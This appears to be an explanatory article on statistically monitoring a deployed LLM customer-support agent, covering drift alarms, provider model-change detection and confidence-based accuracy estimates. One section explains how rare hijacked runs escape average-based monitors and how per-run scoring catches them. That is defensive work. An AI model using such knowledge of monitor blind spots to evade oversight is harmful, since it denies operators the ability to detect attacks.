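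Commercial monitoring tools often use different statistics. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes an industry standard of using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for continuous measures and the Population Stability Index for categories. The index is the sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the labels. It is 0.047 for the two days above, and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.1 as stable. The index ignores sample size, so the same shares would give 0.047 whether the operator had counted 400 tickets or 400,000. It therefore measures the size of a change, whereas the chi-squared test measures how confident the operator can be that a change occurred.

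*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on image classifiers. It corrupted test images in various ways, or removed some of them, and counted how often each test detected the change. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 47% of the changes from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The chi-squared test on predicted labels detected 22%, 46% and 57%, so keeping only the label loses much of the information. These were small classifiers from 2018, and the percentages may not carry over to language models.

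The share of affected inputs mattered as much as the number of inputs. With 1,000 images, the probability-based test caught 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. When only a small share is affected, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead of comparing whole windows.

They also found alarms that required no action. The standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differed significantly, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right, but the classifier handled both sets well. A large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant, so a significant change in scores doesn't always mean that accuracy has fallen.

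### False alarms and delay

Every alarm rule has a setting that exchanges false alarms for speed. SAS, a statistics-software company, describes choosing it through the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. SAS publishes these averages for one-sided CUSUM with a slack of 0.5, where each period is one day for the ticket agent:

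| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to catch a fall of 1 standard error | Days to catch a fall of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

Raising the threshold by one adds one or two days of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. This is a good tradeoff, and it holds generally. According to *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017), when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between them. The delay also depends on how much the scores differ before and after the change, so if they barely differ, no alarm rule can detect the change quickly while keeping false alarms rare.

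*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory within a single answer to detect when a model starts making things up. At equal false-alarm rates, a CUSUM with a learned score detected onsets after 11 to 13 tokens, not counting those it missed, compared with 31 for a simpler detector. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The figures in the SAS table assume that the operator knows the true baseline. AWS recommends at least two weeks of normal data, which here means 5,600 runs. Their mean has a standard error of 0.0021, about a quarter of the daily standard error. If the estimated baseline is too high by that amount, each day CUSUM adds up a shortfall of about 0.25 daily standard errors even though nothing is wrong. According to the SAS figures, this cuts the time between false alarms from 931 days to 142. A baseline that is too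 low makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

The table also assumes independent data, but support tickets are seldom independent. When a server fails, a hundred customers may send in nearly the same complaint within an hour. If the scores of any two tickets from the same day have a correlation of just 0.01, the daily mean's standard error rises from 0.008 to 0.018, and the fall to 0.81 is only 0.56 standard errors instead of 1.25. The operator can avoid underestimating the standard error by measuring how much the daily means vary from day to day instead of calculating the standard error from single runs.

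Correlation between days also causes false alarms. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a sum over many days has about three times the variance it would otherwise have, and CUSUM crosses its threshold far too often. Polunchenko and Raghavan write that earlier studies found "seriously misleading conclusions" when people applied standard charts to such data. A common remedy is to predict each day's score from the previous day's and chart the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal. With half of each deviation carrying over, the ticket agent's operator would need two to three weeks instead of one to catch the fall to 0.81. Weekly patterns are easier to handle because the operator can compare Mondays with Mondays.

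In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that these problems are normal for deployed language models. Users react to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later steps, and the documents a model retrieves change over time. Xie proposes treating the whole history of interactions as one dependent process and raising an alarm the first time a detection statistic exceeds a threshold. The threshold must remain valid when the statistic is checked repeatedly, unlike the thresholds used in ordinary significance tests.

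An operator who runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level every morning would get about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51% chance of at least one within two weeks. CUSUM thresholds already account for daily checking, since SAS specifies the time between false alarms rather than a rate per test. But running several charts at once makes false alarms more frequent. If six independent charts, like the six signals in Melnik's talk, each gave a false alarm every 931 days, together they would produce one about every 155 days. For significance tests, Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This limits false alarms, but each test then needs stronger evidence to detect a change.

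### Rare hijacks and single runs

These rules can work for drift because drift affects many runs. Now suppose that attackers hijack one run in 1,000, and that confidence in a hijacked run is 0.3 lower than usual. That is a large drop, nearly two standard deviations, but it lowers the overall mean by only 0.3 / 1,000, or 0.0003. For this to equal three standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.0001:

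n = (0.16 / 0.0001)² = 2.56 million runs

At 400 runs a day, that takes more than 17 years, during which attackers would hijack about 2,560 runs. CUSUM doesn't help, because a drop of 0.0003 is only 0.04 of a daily standard error, far less than the slack CUSUM subtracts each day. Attackers would have to hijack about 32 of a day's 400 runs to lower that day's mean by three standard errors, so an average can expose a mass attack but not an occasional one.

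The operator can avoid the dilution by scoring each run separately and flagging the lowest scores. If normal and hijacked scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.16, a threshold that flags 5% of normal runs would catch 59% of the hijacked ones. A better detector might catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate. If 100 of 100,000 runs were hijacked, it would flag 90 of them along with 4,995 of the 99,900 normal runs, so only 1.8% of its alarms would be real.

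For the ticket agent, this means about 20 alarms a day, but only about one real alarm every three days. Staff would soon stop reading them. To make half of the alarms real without losing any detections, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%. An automatic response is more practical, such as requiring a second check before the agent e-mails an outside address. Twenty extra checks a day are a small burden, even if nearly all of them are unnecessary.

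### What else moves the score

When an alarm does go off, drift in the tickets is only one of the possible causes. Several others have nothing to do with the tickets' content or with an attacker:

- **The provider changes the model or the way it runs.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.
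- **The operator changes the prompt template, the search system or the documents behind it.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that such updates can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code.
- **Someone changes a sampling setting.** A lower temperature makes repeated answers agree more often, which raises a score based on agreement even though the model knows no more than before.
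- **Prompts grow longer.** *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists this among the causes of silent drift, because a fuller context can degrade output. None of these changes needs to raise the error rate that ordinary server monitoring measures.
- **The mix of tasks changes.** Suppose the agent averages 0.86 on billing tickets and 0.74 on login tickets, and a third of all tickets concern logging in. The overall mean is 0.82. If the share of login tickets rises to 42%, the mean falls to 0.81, although the agent is exactly as confident as before on both kinds.

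The last of these is the easiest to check, because the operator can chart each kind of ticket separately. However, each chart then has fewer runs and therefore more noise.

A judge model's scores can also change because the judge's setup has changed. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a judge rates product recommendations at a large American retailer from 1 to 10. The researchers changed the response format and scoring instructions for their judge, OpenAI's o3, and tested it on about 420 pairs of products that people had labelled. On the same pairs, the share that o3 flagged as bad fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.829. With the same new instructions, GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

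An operator who saw only the lower alert rate would conclude that the recommendations had improved. Nesen and colleagues also found that judges differ in how they use the 1-to-10 scale, so a new judge needs a new threshold. Their system keeps a separate history for each recommendation strategy and checks for abrupt changes separately from gradual ones.

### Tracking a model through its log-probabilities

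An operator can check whether the provider has changed the model by repeatedly sending it the same input. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, up to 20 depending on the provider.

The log-probabilities differ a little each time even when nothing has changed, because requests share hardware with other users' traffic. The researchers therefore collect several responses from each of two periods and calculate

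difference = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If a token is missing from one response's list, it gets the lowest log-probability in that list. A permutation test then shows whether the difference exceeds normal variation.

The sensitivity test used 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some were trained a little further, some had a fraction of their weights removed, and others had random noise added. The single-letter method distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and comparing accuracy reached 0.878, and a test that compares longer samples of text reached 0.670. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with the single-letter method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples. The single-letter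 method could detect even one step of further training, but had more trouble with LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with those of the day before. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

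Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. It flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two other companies didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens. Because the method compares neighbouring days, its baseline moves, so it might miss a provider shifting traffic to a new model over several weeks.

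The method needs log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway returned them, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer them. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. At a temperature of zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes give one of the two and sometimes the other. After even a tiny change in the model, only one of the two tokens still appears.

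The researchers sent each of five such prompts to 53 endpoints three times a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The notice confirms at least one alarm, whereas the earlier study couldn't confirm any. But the researchers chose mainly cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning. It would probably be hard to use on GPT-6 Astra because developers can't set that model's temperature.

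### Separating the causes with fixed tests

A change in the response to "x" can't come from the customers, since no customer wrote it. The operator can apply the same logic to the whole agent by setting aside, say, 200 old tickets and running them through it every day, with the current prompt template, settings and documents, but with tools that don't really send e-mail. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar system for customer-service chatbots. It repeats a full set of tests against the live prompt every day and treats a new failure as drift, so it finds problems within 24 hours.

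Together with the live scores, these two tests narrow down the cause:

| Bare prompt ("x") | Fixed tickets | Live tickets | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The provider changed the model or how it runs |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The operator's template, settings or documents changed |
| Same | Same | Changed | The incoming tickets changed, in mix or content, or include attacks |
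| Changed | Same | Same | The model changed, with little effect on this task |

Fixed tickets also give a clearer signal than live ones. Much of the 0.16 standard deviation comes from some tickets being harder than others, and this variation cancels out when the operator compares each ticket's score with its own earlier score. Suppose the difference between two runs of the same ticket has a standard deviation of 0.04. With 200 tickets, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0028, so a fall of 0.01 is 3.5 standard errors on the first day. CUSUM took a week to detect a fall of that size in the live tickets.

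If the operator switched to a new model and a new prompt on the same day, the table can't show which change lowered confidence. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends changing one thing at a time. The operator can run the fixed tickets with the old prompt on the new model, and with the new prompt on the old model if the provider still offers it. If confidence falls only in the first run, the new model caused the drop. If it falls only when both changes are made together, the new prompt doesn't suit the new model.

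Fixed tests also miss some problems. If a fault affects only some of a provider's servers, all 200 tickets may go to unaffected servers on a given day. Old tickets don't mention products launched since, so they can't show how the agent handles questions about those products. Fixed tickets reveal concept drift, such as a new definition of "urgent", only if the operator checks the agent's answers against correct ones and updates the correct answers whenever the rules change.

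## When a fall in average confidence measures a fall in accuracy

Suppose the alarm has gone off, the fixed tests point to the incoming tickets as the cause, and the ticket agent's average confidence has dropped from 0.82 to 0.76. The agent may now be getting six more tickets in every hundred wrong, but its accuracy may also have fallen much further, stayed the same, or even risen.

### The calibration condition

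The conclusion is safe if the agent is calibrated on the new tickets. To see why, group those tickets by confidence score and write both averages as sums over the scores:

mean confidence = sum of (share of tickets with score s) × s

accuracy = sum of (share of tickets with score s) × (accuracy on those tickets)

For a calibrated agent, the accuracy at each score equals the score, so the sums match term by term and the totals are equal. In general, the two differ by the average overconfidence, which is the score minus the accuracy at that score, averaged over all tickets:

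accuracy = mean confidence − average overconfidence

An uncalibrated agent's average confidence can match its accuracy by luck. Suppose an agent gets 80% of tickets right whatever its confidence score, and half the tickets score 0.90 and half 0.70. Its average confidence is 0.80, which matches its accuracy. If all the tickets start to score 0.90, average confidence rises to 0.90 but accuracy stays at 80%.

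Both sums use the new tickets, so the agent has to be calibrated on those. The operator can measure calibration on January's tickets, because staff have supplied the right answers, but can't measure it on June's without right answers for June. With enough of those answers, the operator could count the mistakes directly instead of estimating them.

In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved that if scores are calibrated, their mean is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and approaches the true value as the number of cases grows. The agent's actual results still vary by chance. If half of a day's 400 tickets have a calibrated score of 0.95 and half 0.65, the share the agent gets right will be within about 0.036 of the mean score, 0.80, on 95% of days. In simulations, Kivimäki and colleagues found that intervals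 of this kind contained the true accuracy about as often as they should.

Calibration can survive a change in the inputs. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derived the exact condition for this when the right answer to each input stays the same. Among all the inputs that get a given score, the average chance of a right answer must be the same before and after the shift. In their example, the inputs move from one side of zero to the other, but the classifier's score and its true chance of being right are each symmetric around zero. It gives 0.75 to cases with a true chance of 0.5 both before and after the shift, so its calibration error is unchanged.

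The condition can fail when different kinds of ticket get the same score. Suppose billing and login tickets both score 0.80, but the agent gets 90% of the billing tickets right and 70% of the login tickets. With equal numbers of each, it is calibrated at 0.80. If input drift raises the share of login tickets to 80%, and the agent's accuracy on each kind doesn't change, its overall accuracy falls to 0.74 while its average confidence stays at 0.80.

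### Three estimators that need no new labels

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn a set of unlabelled scores into an estimate of accuracy. The simplest, average confidence (AC), takes the mean score at face value:

AC estimate = new mean confidence

This requires calibration on the new inputs, and many models are overconfident even on the old ones. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which starts from the known accuracy on old inputs and subtracts the fall in confidence:

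DoC estimate = old accuracy − (old mean confidence − new mean confidence)

DoC works even when a model is overconfident, as long as the average overconfidence stays the same. Guillory and colleagues also tried a trained version. They corrupted labelled images in various ways, measured how far confidence and accuracy fell on each corrupted set, and fitted a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. The line is useful only if real shifts follow the same pattern as the artificial ones.

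Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts low scores instead of averaging all of them. The operator first finds a threshold t on the old, labelled inputs such that

share of old scores below t = old error rate

and then applies the same threshold to the new inputs:

ATC estimate = 1 − share of new scores below t

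The score can be the model's highest class probability or its negative entropy. ATC requires only that the number of cases below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors, even if those cases aren't the ones the model gets wrong.

Suppose staff checked a sample of old tickets and found that the agent was right on 78% of them, with a mean confidence of 0.82. The mean confidence on new tickets is now 0.76. AC gives an estimated accuracy of 76%, and DoC gives 78 − 6 = 72%. For ATC, the operator finds the score that 22% of the old tickets fell below, say 0.71. If 31% of the new tickets fall below it, the estimate is 69%. Without new labels, the operator can't tell which of the three estimates is closest.

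If the agent was calibrated on the old tickets, AC and DoC give the same accuracy estimate. Otherwise, DoC is closer to the true accuracy when the agent is still overconfident (or still underconfident) by more than half as much as before. Kivimäki and colleagues write that DoC can improve on AC only if the overconfidence or underconfidence grows, but that condition is stricter than necessary. For example, if overconfidence shrinks from six points to four, AC is off by four points and DoC by only two.

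### How close the estimates come

Most tests of these estimators use image classifiers. Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on six natural shifts, including sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points for AC, 7.2 for plain DoC and 5.0 for trained DoC. AC usually overestimated accuracy, so a fall in mean confidence would have indicated a problem but understated its size.

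The estimates were far worse on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. AC was off by 47.6 points and trained DoC by 38.9. Attackers also select inputs for their effect on the model, which is one reason to be wary of using these estimators when attacks are the concern.

Garg and colleagues compared all three methods after rescaling the scores to fit the old data. These are average errors in percentage points, with the entropy version of ATC:

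| New inputs | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

The researchers used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the text data, which are the reviews and comments. All three estimators do worst in the last row, where the broad categories are the same as in training but the particular kinds of animal are new. This row is the closest match to a product launch, where the four priorities stay the same but the tickets concern something the agent has never seen.

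AC sometimes estimates accuracy better than ATC does. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated confidence scores that were calibrated by construction, and gradually changed their mix so that accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC's estimates were right on average throughout, while ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy. They conclude that how the estimators rank depends heavily on the case.

More recent work tries to improve the estimators' initial calibration. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that classifiers tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, and that a single correction for all classes leaves both errors in place. For example, suppose the ticket agent is right on 83% of tickets, whichever label it gives. Its mean score is 0.85 on the 90% of tickets it labels routine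 and 0.65 on the 10% it labels urgent, so its overall confidence is 0.83, which matches its accuracy. If it later labels 30% of tickets urgent, mean confidence falls to 0.79, though its accuracy hasn't changed.

The tool MOVAL fits a separate correction for each class and combines several kinds of score. In tests on six tasks with 6,572 test settings in total, it reportedly reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification. But the tasks used natural and medical images, and the shifts came mainly from differences in how the images were acquired, such as a different scanner. It is unknown whether the gain carries over to an agent's decisions.

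A method called PAPE instead recalibrates the scores on old labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. In a slide presentation, *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods tested on more than 900 combinations of models and United States census data. Kivimäki adds that it may fail when the right answers change or when new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones. The product launch in Melnik's scenario involves both.

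### One starting point, three shifts

A small example shows where such errors come from. Half the tickets are easy, with a confidence and accuracy of 0.95, and half are hard, with 0.65 for both. The agent is calibrated, and its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. Three different things could then happen:

- **More hard tickets.** The mix moves from 50/50 to 20% easy and 80% hard. Accuracy and mean confidence both become 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71.
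- **A new policy.** The company changes its rules, and 30% of the answers that used to be right on easy tickets are now wrong. Accuracy on easy tickets falls to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, and overall accuracy to about 0.66. The tickets and the agent are the same as before, so mean confidence is still 0.80.
- **New wording.** Customers start to use a new contact form, and the unfamiliar phrasing lowers every score by 0.10. The agent gets just as many tickets right as before.

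For ATC, suppose that scores vary by a few hundredths within each group. The threshold then falls inside the hard group, with 40% of the hard tickets below it, since 40% of one half is the overall error rate of 20%. The estimates come out as follows:

| Shift | True accuracy | AC and DoC estimate | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| More hard tickets | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
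| New policy | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New wording | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When there are more hard tickets, the alarm is correct and AC estimates the loss of accuracy exactly. ATC overstates the loss because it counts 40% of hard tickets as errors, while the agent gets only 35% of them wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same bias in their simulation. The new wording makes ATC's estimate less accurate than AC's because it pushes the entire hard group below the threshold.

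A more sensitive alarm wouldn't help separate the cases. With 400 tickets a day, the standard error of the daily mean is 0.0075, so the extra hard tickets lower the mean by 12 standard errors and the new wording lowers it by 13. Both would set off CUSUM on the first day, although only one involves a loss of accuracy.

The operator could plot all the scores instead of looking only at their mean. With more hard tickets, there are still two clusters, at 0.95 and 0.65, but their sizes have changed. With the new wording, both clusters have moved down. The plot therefore helps to distinguish the two causes, but a downward shift doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen too. If the new form also left out details the agent needs, its accuracy might fall by ten points in both groups, and the plot would look the same as in the harmless case.

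### Why concept drift can be invisible

The new policy in the example is concept drift, and no adjustment of the alarm would have caught it. The agent's model is frozen, so its score depends only on the input and perhaps on some random sampling:

score = function of (frozen model, input, random draw)

This formula doesn't include the right answer, so a new policy doesn't change the distribution of scores as long as customers send the same kinds of ticket. An alarm based on the scores will then go off at its false-alarm rate.

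The argument applies to every score the operator can compute from the inputs and the frozen model, including a probe's output. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to estimate how likely a safety classifier (a model that blocks harmful messages) is to be wrong under its operator's policy. The average of these estimates measures the error rate only while the probe is calibrated to current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their monitor can miss a change in accuracy that leaves the rates it tracks unchanged.

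Concept drift can affect confidence if it also changes what the agent reads. If the agent looks up the company's policy before each decision, a policy change alters its input. Confidence might then fall because the new rule is harder to apply, or the agent might follow the rule and make no mistakes. Customers whose tickets went to the wrong team may also write back to complain, which changes the mix of tickets, but only after the mistakes have affected them.

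### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved a more general limit. An operator may know everything about the old tickets and their right answers, and everything about the new tickets except their right answers. Even then, if the agent could be any classifier, the operator can determine its accuracy on the new tickets only if this knowledge fits just one relationship between those tickets and their right answers.

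The proof considers two possibilities that both fit what the operator knows but disagree about the likely answers to some tickets. A classifier that gives the second possibility's likely answers on those tickets is more accurate if the second possibility is true than if the first is. But the operator sees the same tickets and scores in both cases, so an estimator of accuracy returns the same number in both and must be wrong in at least one.

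This can happen even without a change of policy. Suppose an agent only has to decide whether a ticket is urgent, and half of the tickets are. An error code appears in 90% of urgent tickets and 30% of the others, and the agent marks a ticket urgent whenever it contains a code. It is then right on 75% of tickets with a code and 87.5% of those without. It reports those figures as its confidence, so its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. Then the share of tickets with a code rises from 60% to 78%, and mean confidence falls to 0.78. At least two explanations fit:

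- **Tickets with codes have become more common, and 75% of them are still urgent.** Accuracy has fallen to 0.78, as the confidence score indicates. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- **An outage has made 80% of tickets urgent, and codes still appear in 90% of urgent tickets and 30% of the others.** Accuracy has risen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. This is label shift.

No single estimator can be right about both of these cases, as Garg and colleagues show with a similar pair. ATC and DoC can still be useful, but the operator has to know something about the cause of a shift before trusting their estimates.

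In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by a wrong assumption. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. In one scenario, customers really had become less active. In another, a failed database operation replaced the activity figures of a random half of the customers with zeros. In both scenarios, the operator sees a drop in recorded activity.

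They also tested two estimators that don't use confidence. Both estimate the F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that reflects both missed cancellations and false predictions of them. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, and is valid if the population has changed. Its average error was 0.01 when customers had become less active and 0.16 when the database had failed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which is valid if only the recording has changed. Its average error was 0.41 when customers had become less active and 0.05 when the database had failed. When both problems occurred together, the error was 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport. Assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error, 0.06.

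The ticket agent faces the same ambiguity when it looks up customer accounts. Many tickets from customers who appear to have no purchase history could mean that the company has gained many new customers or that the lookup tool is returning empty records. An operator who checks the tool's logs can rule out one of these explanations before estimating anything.

### What a few labels add

Staff can detect a fall in accuracy that the scores don't show by checking a small random sample of tickets. Under the new policy, the agent's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.66. If staff check 100 tickets, less than 4% of the 2,800 the agent handles in a week, they can expect about 66 right answers instead of 80. A result below 72 would be rare if accuracy were still 0.80. Smaller falls require larger samples. For a fall of five percentage points to equal three standard errors, staff would have to check nearly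 600 tickets.

Which tickets staff check also matters. Many companies would miss the problem here because they would review only the lowest-confidence decisions, which are most likely to be wrong. The new policy affects only the easy tickets, and the agent still gets 65% of the hard ones right. If staff checked just 25 high-confidence tickets, they would find about 17 right answers instead of 24. Checking some tickets at every level of confidence also tests calibration directly, and the operator can use the results to correct the scores.

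An operator can also use the labels to train a second model to predict where the agent fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) calls this an audit model. It learns from a small labelled sample of new cases whether the old model was right, so it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Its inputs can include the case itself, how far the case is from the old data, and the old model's confidence. It could learn, for example, that a score of 0.95 is no longer reliable on tickets about refunds.

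Sandoval and Topcu use an alarm to decide when to collect such labels. In simulations with Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, they gradually added a category of harmful material that the probes had not been trained on. When the alarm went off, their system obtained a limited number of labels for recent traffic and retrained the probes. Retraining restored performance to roughly its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, without changing the classifier.

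## How language models' confidence behaves when inputs shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that neural-network classifiers become less well calibrated as data move away from the training data, so their confidence falls less than their accuracy. If the ticket agent follows this pattern, a fall in its mean confidence from 0.82 to 0.76 means its accuracy has dropped by more than six percentage points.

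Newer language models show a similar pattern. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on five sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Token probabilities were consistently too high, and they exceeded accuracy by substantially more on the sets where a model was less accurate. The confidence that models stated in their answers had the same problem. But the study compared easy question sets with hard ones, and an operator needs to know how confidence changes when inputs shift from familiar to new.

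### Confidence and accuracy on new tasks

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this on models doing much the same job as the ticket agent, which is to choose one option from a list. They number the options in the prompt, start the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and read off the probability of each number. The familiar tasks were sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, answering yes/no questions about a passage and answering school science questions. There were three new tasks:

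- Banking77, which sorts messages from bank customers into 77 kinds of request
- Twitter-Fin, which sorts financial tweets into 20 topics
- MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each

Saeed and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but not mean confidence. Mean confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. The table makes that assumption for two models as their developer released them, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters:

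| Task | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B confidence | 4B accuracy | 4B confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 73.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Banking77 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 55.4% | 95.4% |
| Twitter-Fin | 27.6% | 85.8% | 60.2% | 97.7% |
| MMLU | 43.4% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 97.0% |

On the tweets, the larger model's accuracy fell by 31 points, but its confidence fell by about two points. The DoC estimator would have put its accuracy at 89%, when it was actually 60%.

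Correcting the models' scores on familiar data made their confidence fall much more on new tasks. Saeed and colleagues trained both models further on the familiar tasks and then applied temperature scaling, which divides the option scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data. The reported calibration errors imply that the smaller model's mean confidence then fell from at least 77% on familiar tasks to at most 30% on Banking77, while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 19.2%. The larger model's confidence fell from at least 88% to at most 69%, and its accuracy from 91.4% to 56.3%. Neither correction used labels from the new tasks. Calibration error was still 8 to 17 points on the new tasks, compared with 2 to 4 on the familiar ones.

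Part of the fall on Banking77 comes from the number of options. The smaller model got 81% right when it chose from only five of the 77 kinds of request, 62% with 20, and 19% with all 77. A longer list also tends to lower confidence, whatever the subject, because the probability is spread over more options. The ticket agent would still have four priorities to choose from after a product launch, so MMLU, which has four options per question, is the closer comparison. On MMLU, the corrected larger model's confidence fell from at least 88% to at most 79%, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 71%.

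### Which signals set off an alarm

Saeed and colleagues also tested how well different signals detect a shift. They built streams of 200 familiar items followed by 200 in which a quarter, half or all came from a changed source. They used CUSUM for most signals and a chi-squared test on the last 50 items for the model's chosen labels. They set each alarm to go off in at most 5% of streams with no change.

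The table gives the percentage of streams in which each alarm went off when all later items came from the changed source. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model and the second for the larger, both after the further training.

| Signal | New tasks | Requests no option covers | New mix of labels | Altered option list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
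| Entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Input distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Learned risk score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Chosen labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

The probability of the chosen option was a good alarm for new tasks, going off after an average of 6 items on the smaller model and 22 on the larger one. At 400 tickets a day, 22 arrive in a little over an hour. The result for the larger model is an average over three tasks, so the alarm must have gone off in at least 91% of the MMLU streams, even though confidence fell much less than accuracy there. A small fall in confidence can therefore be easy to detect and still be a poor measure of how many answers are wrong.

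Entropy did far worse, although it comes from the same probabilities. Saeed and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that they divide entropy by its maximum for the number of options. A model that splits its probability evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, which is 50% of the maximum for four options but only 16% for 77. The same uncertainty therefore looks like higher confidence on the longer list. Melnik's entropy signal for ticket priorities wouldn't have this problem, because the number of priorities stays at four. But an operator who compares entropy across decisions with different numbers of options could miss a loss of accuracy.

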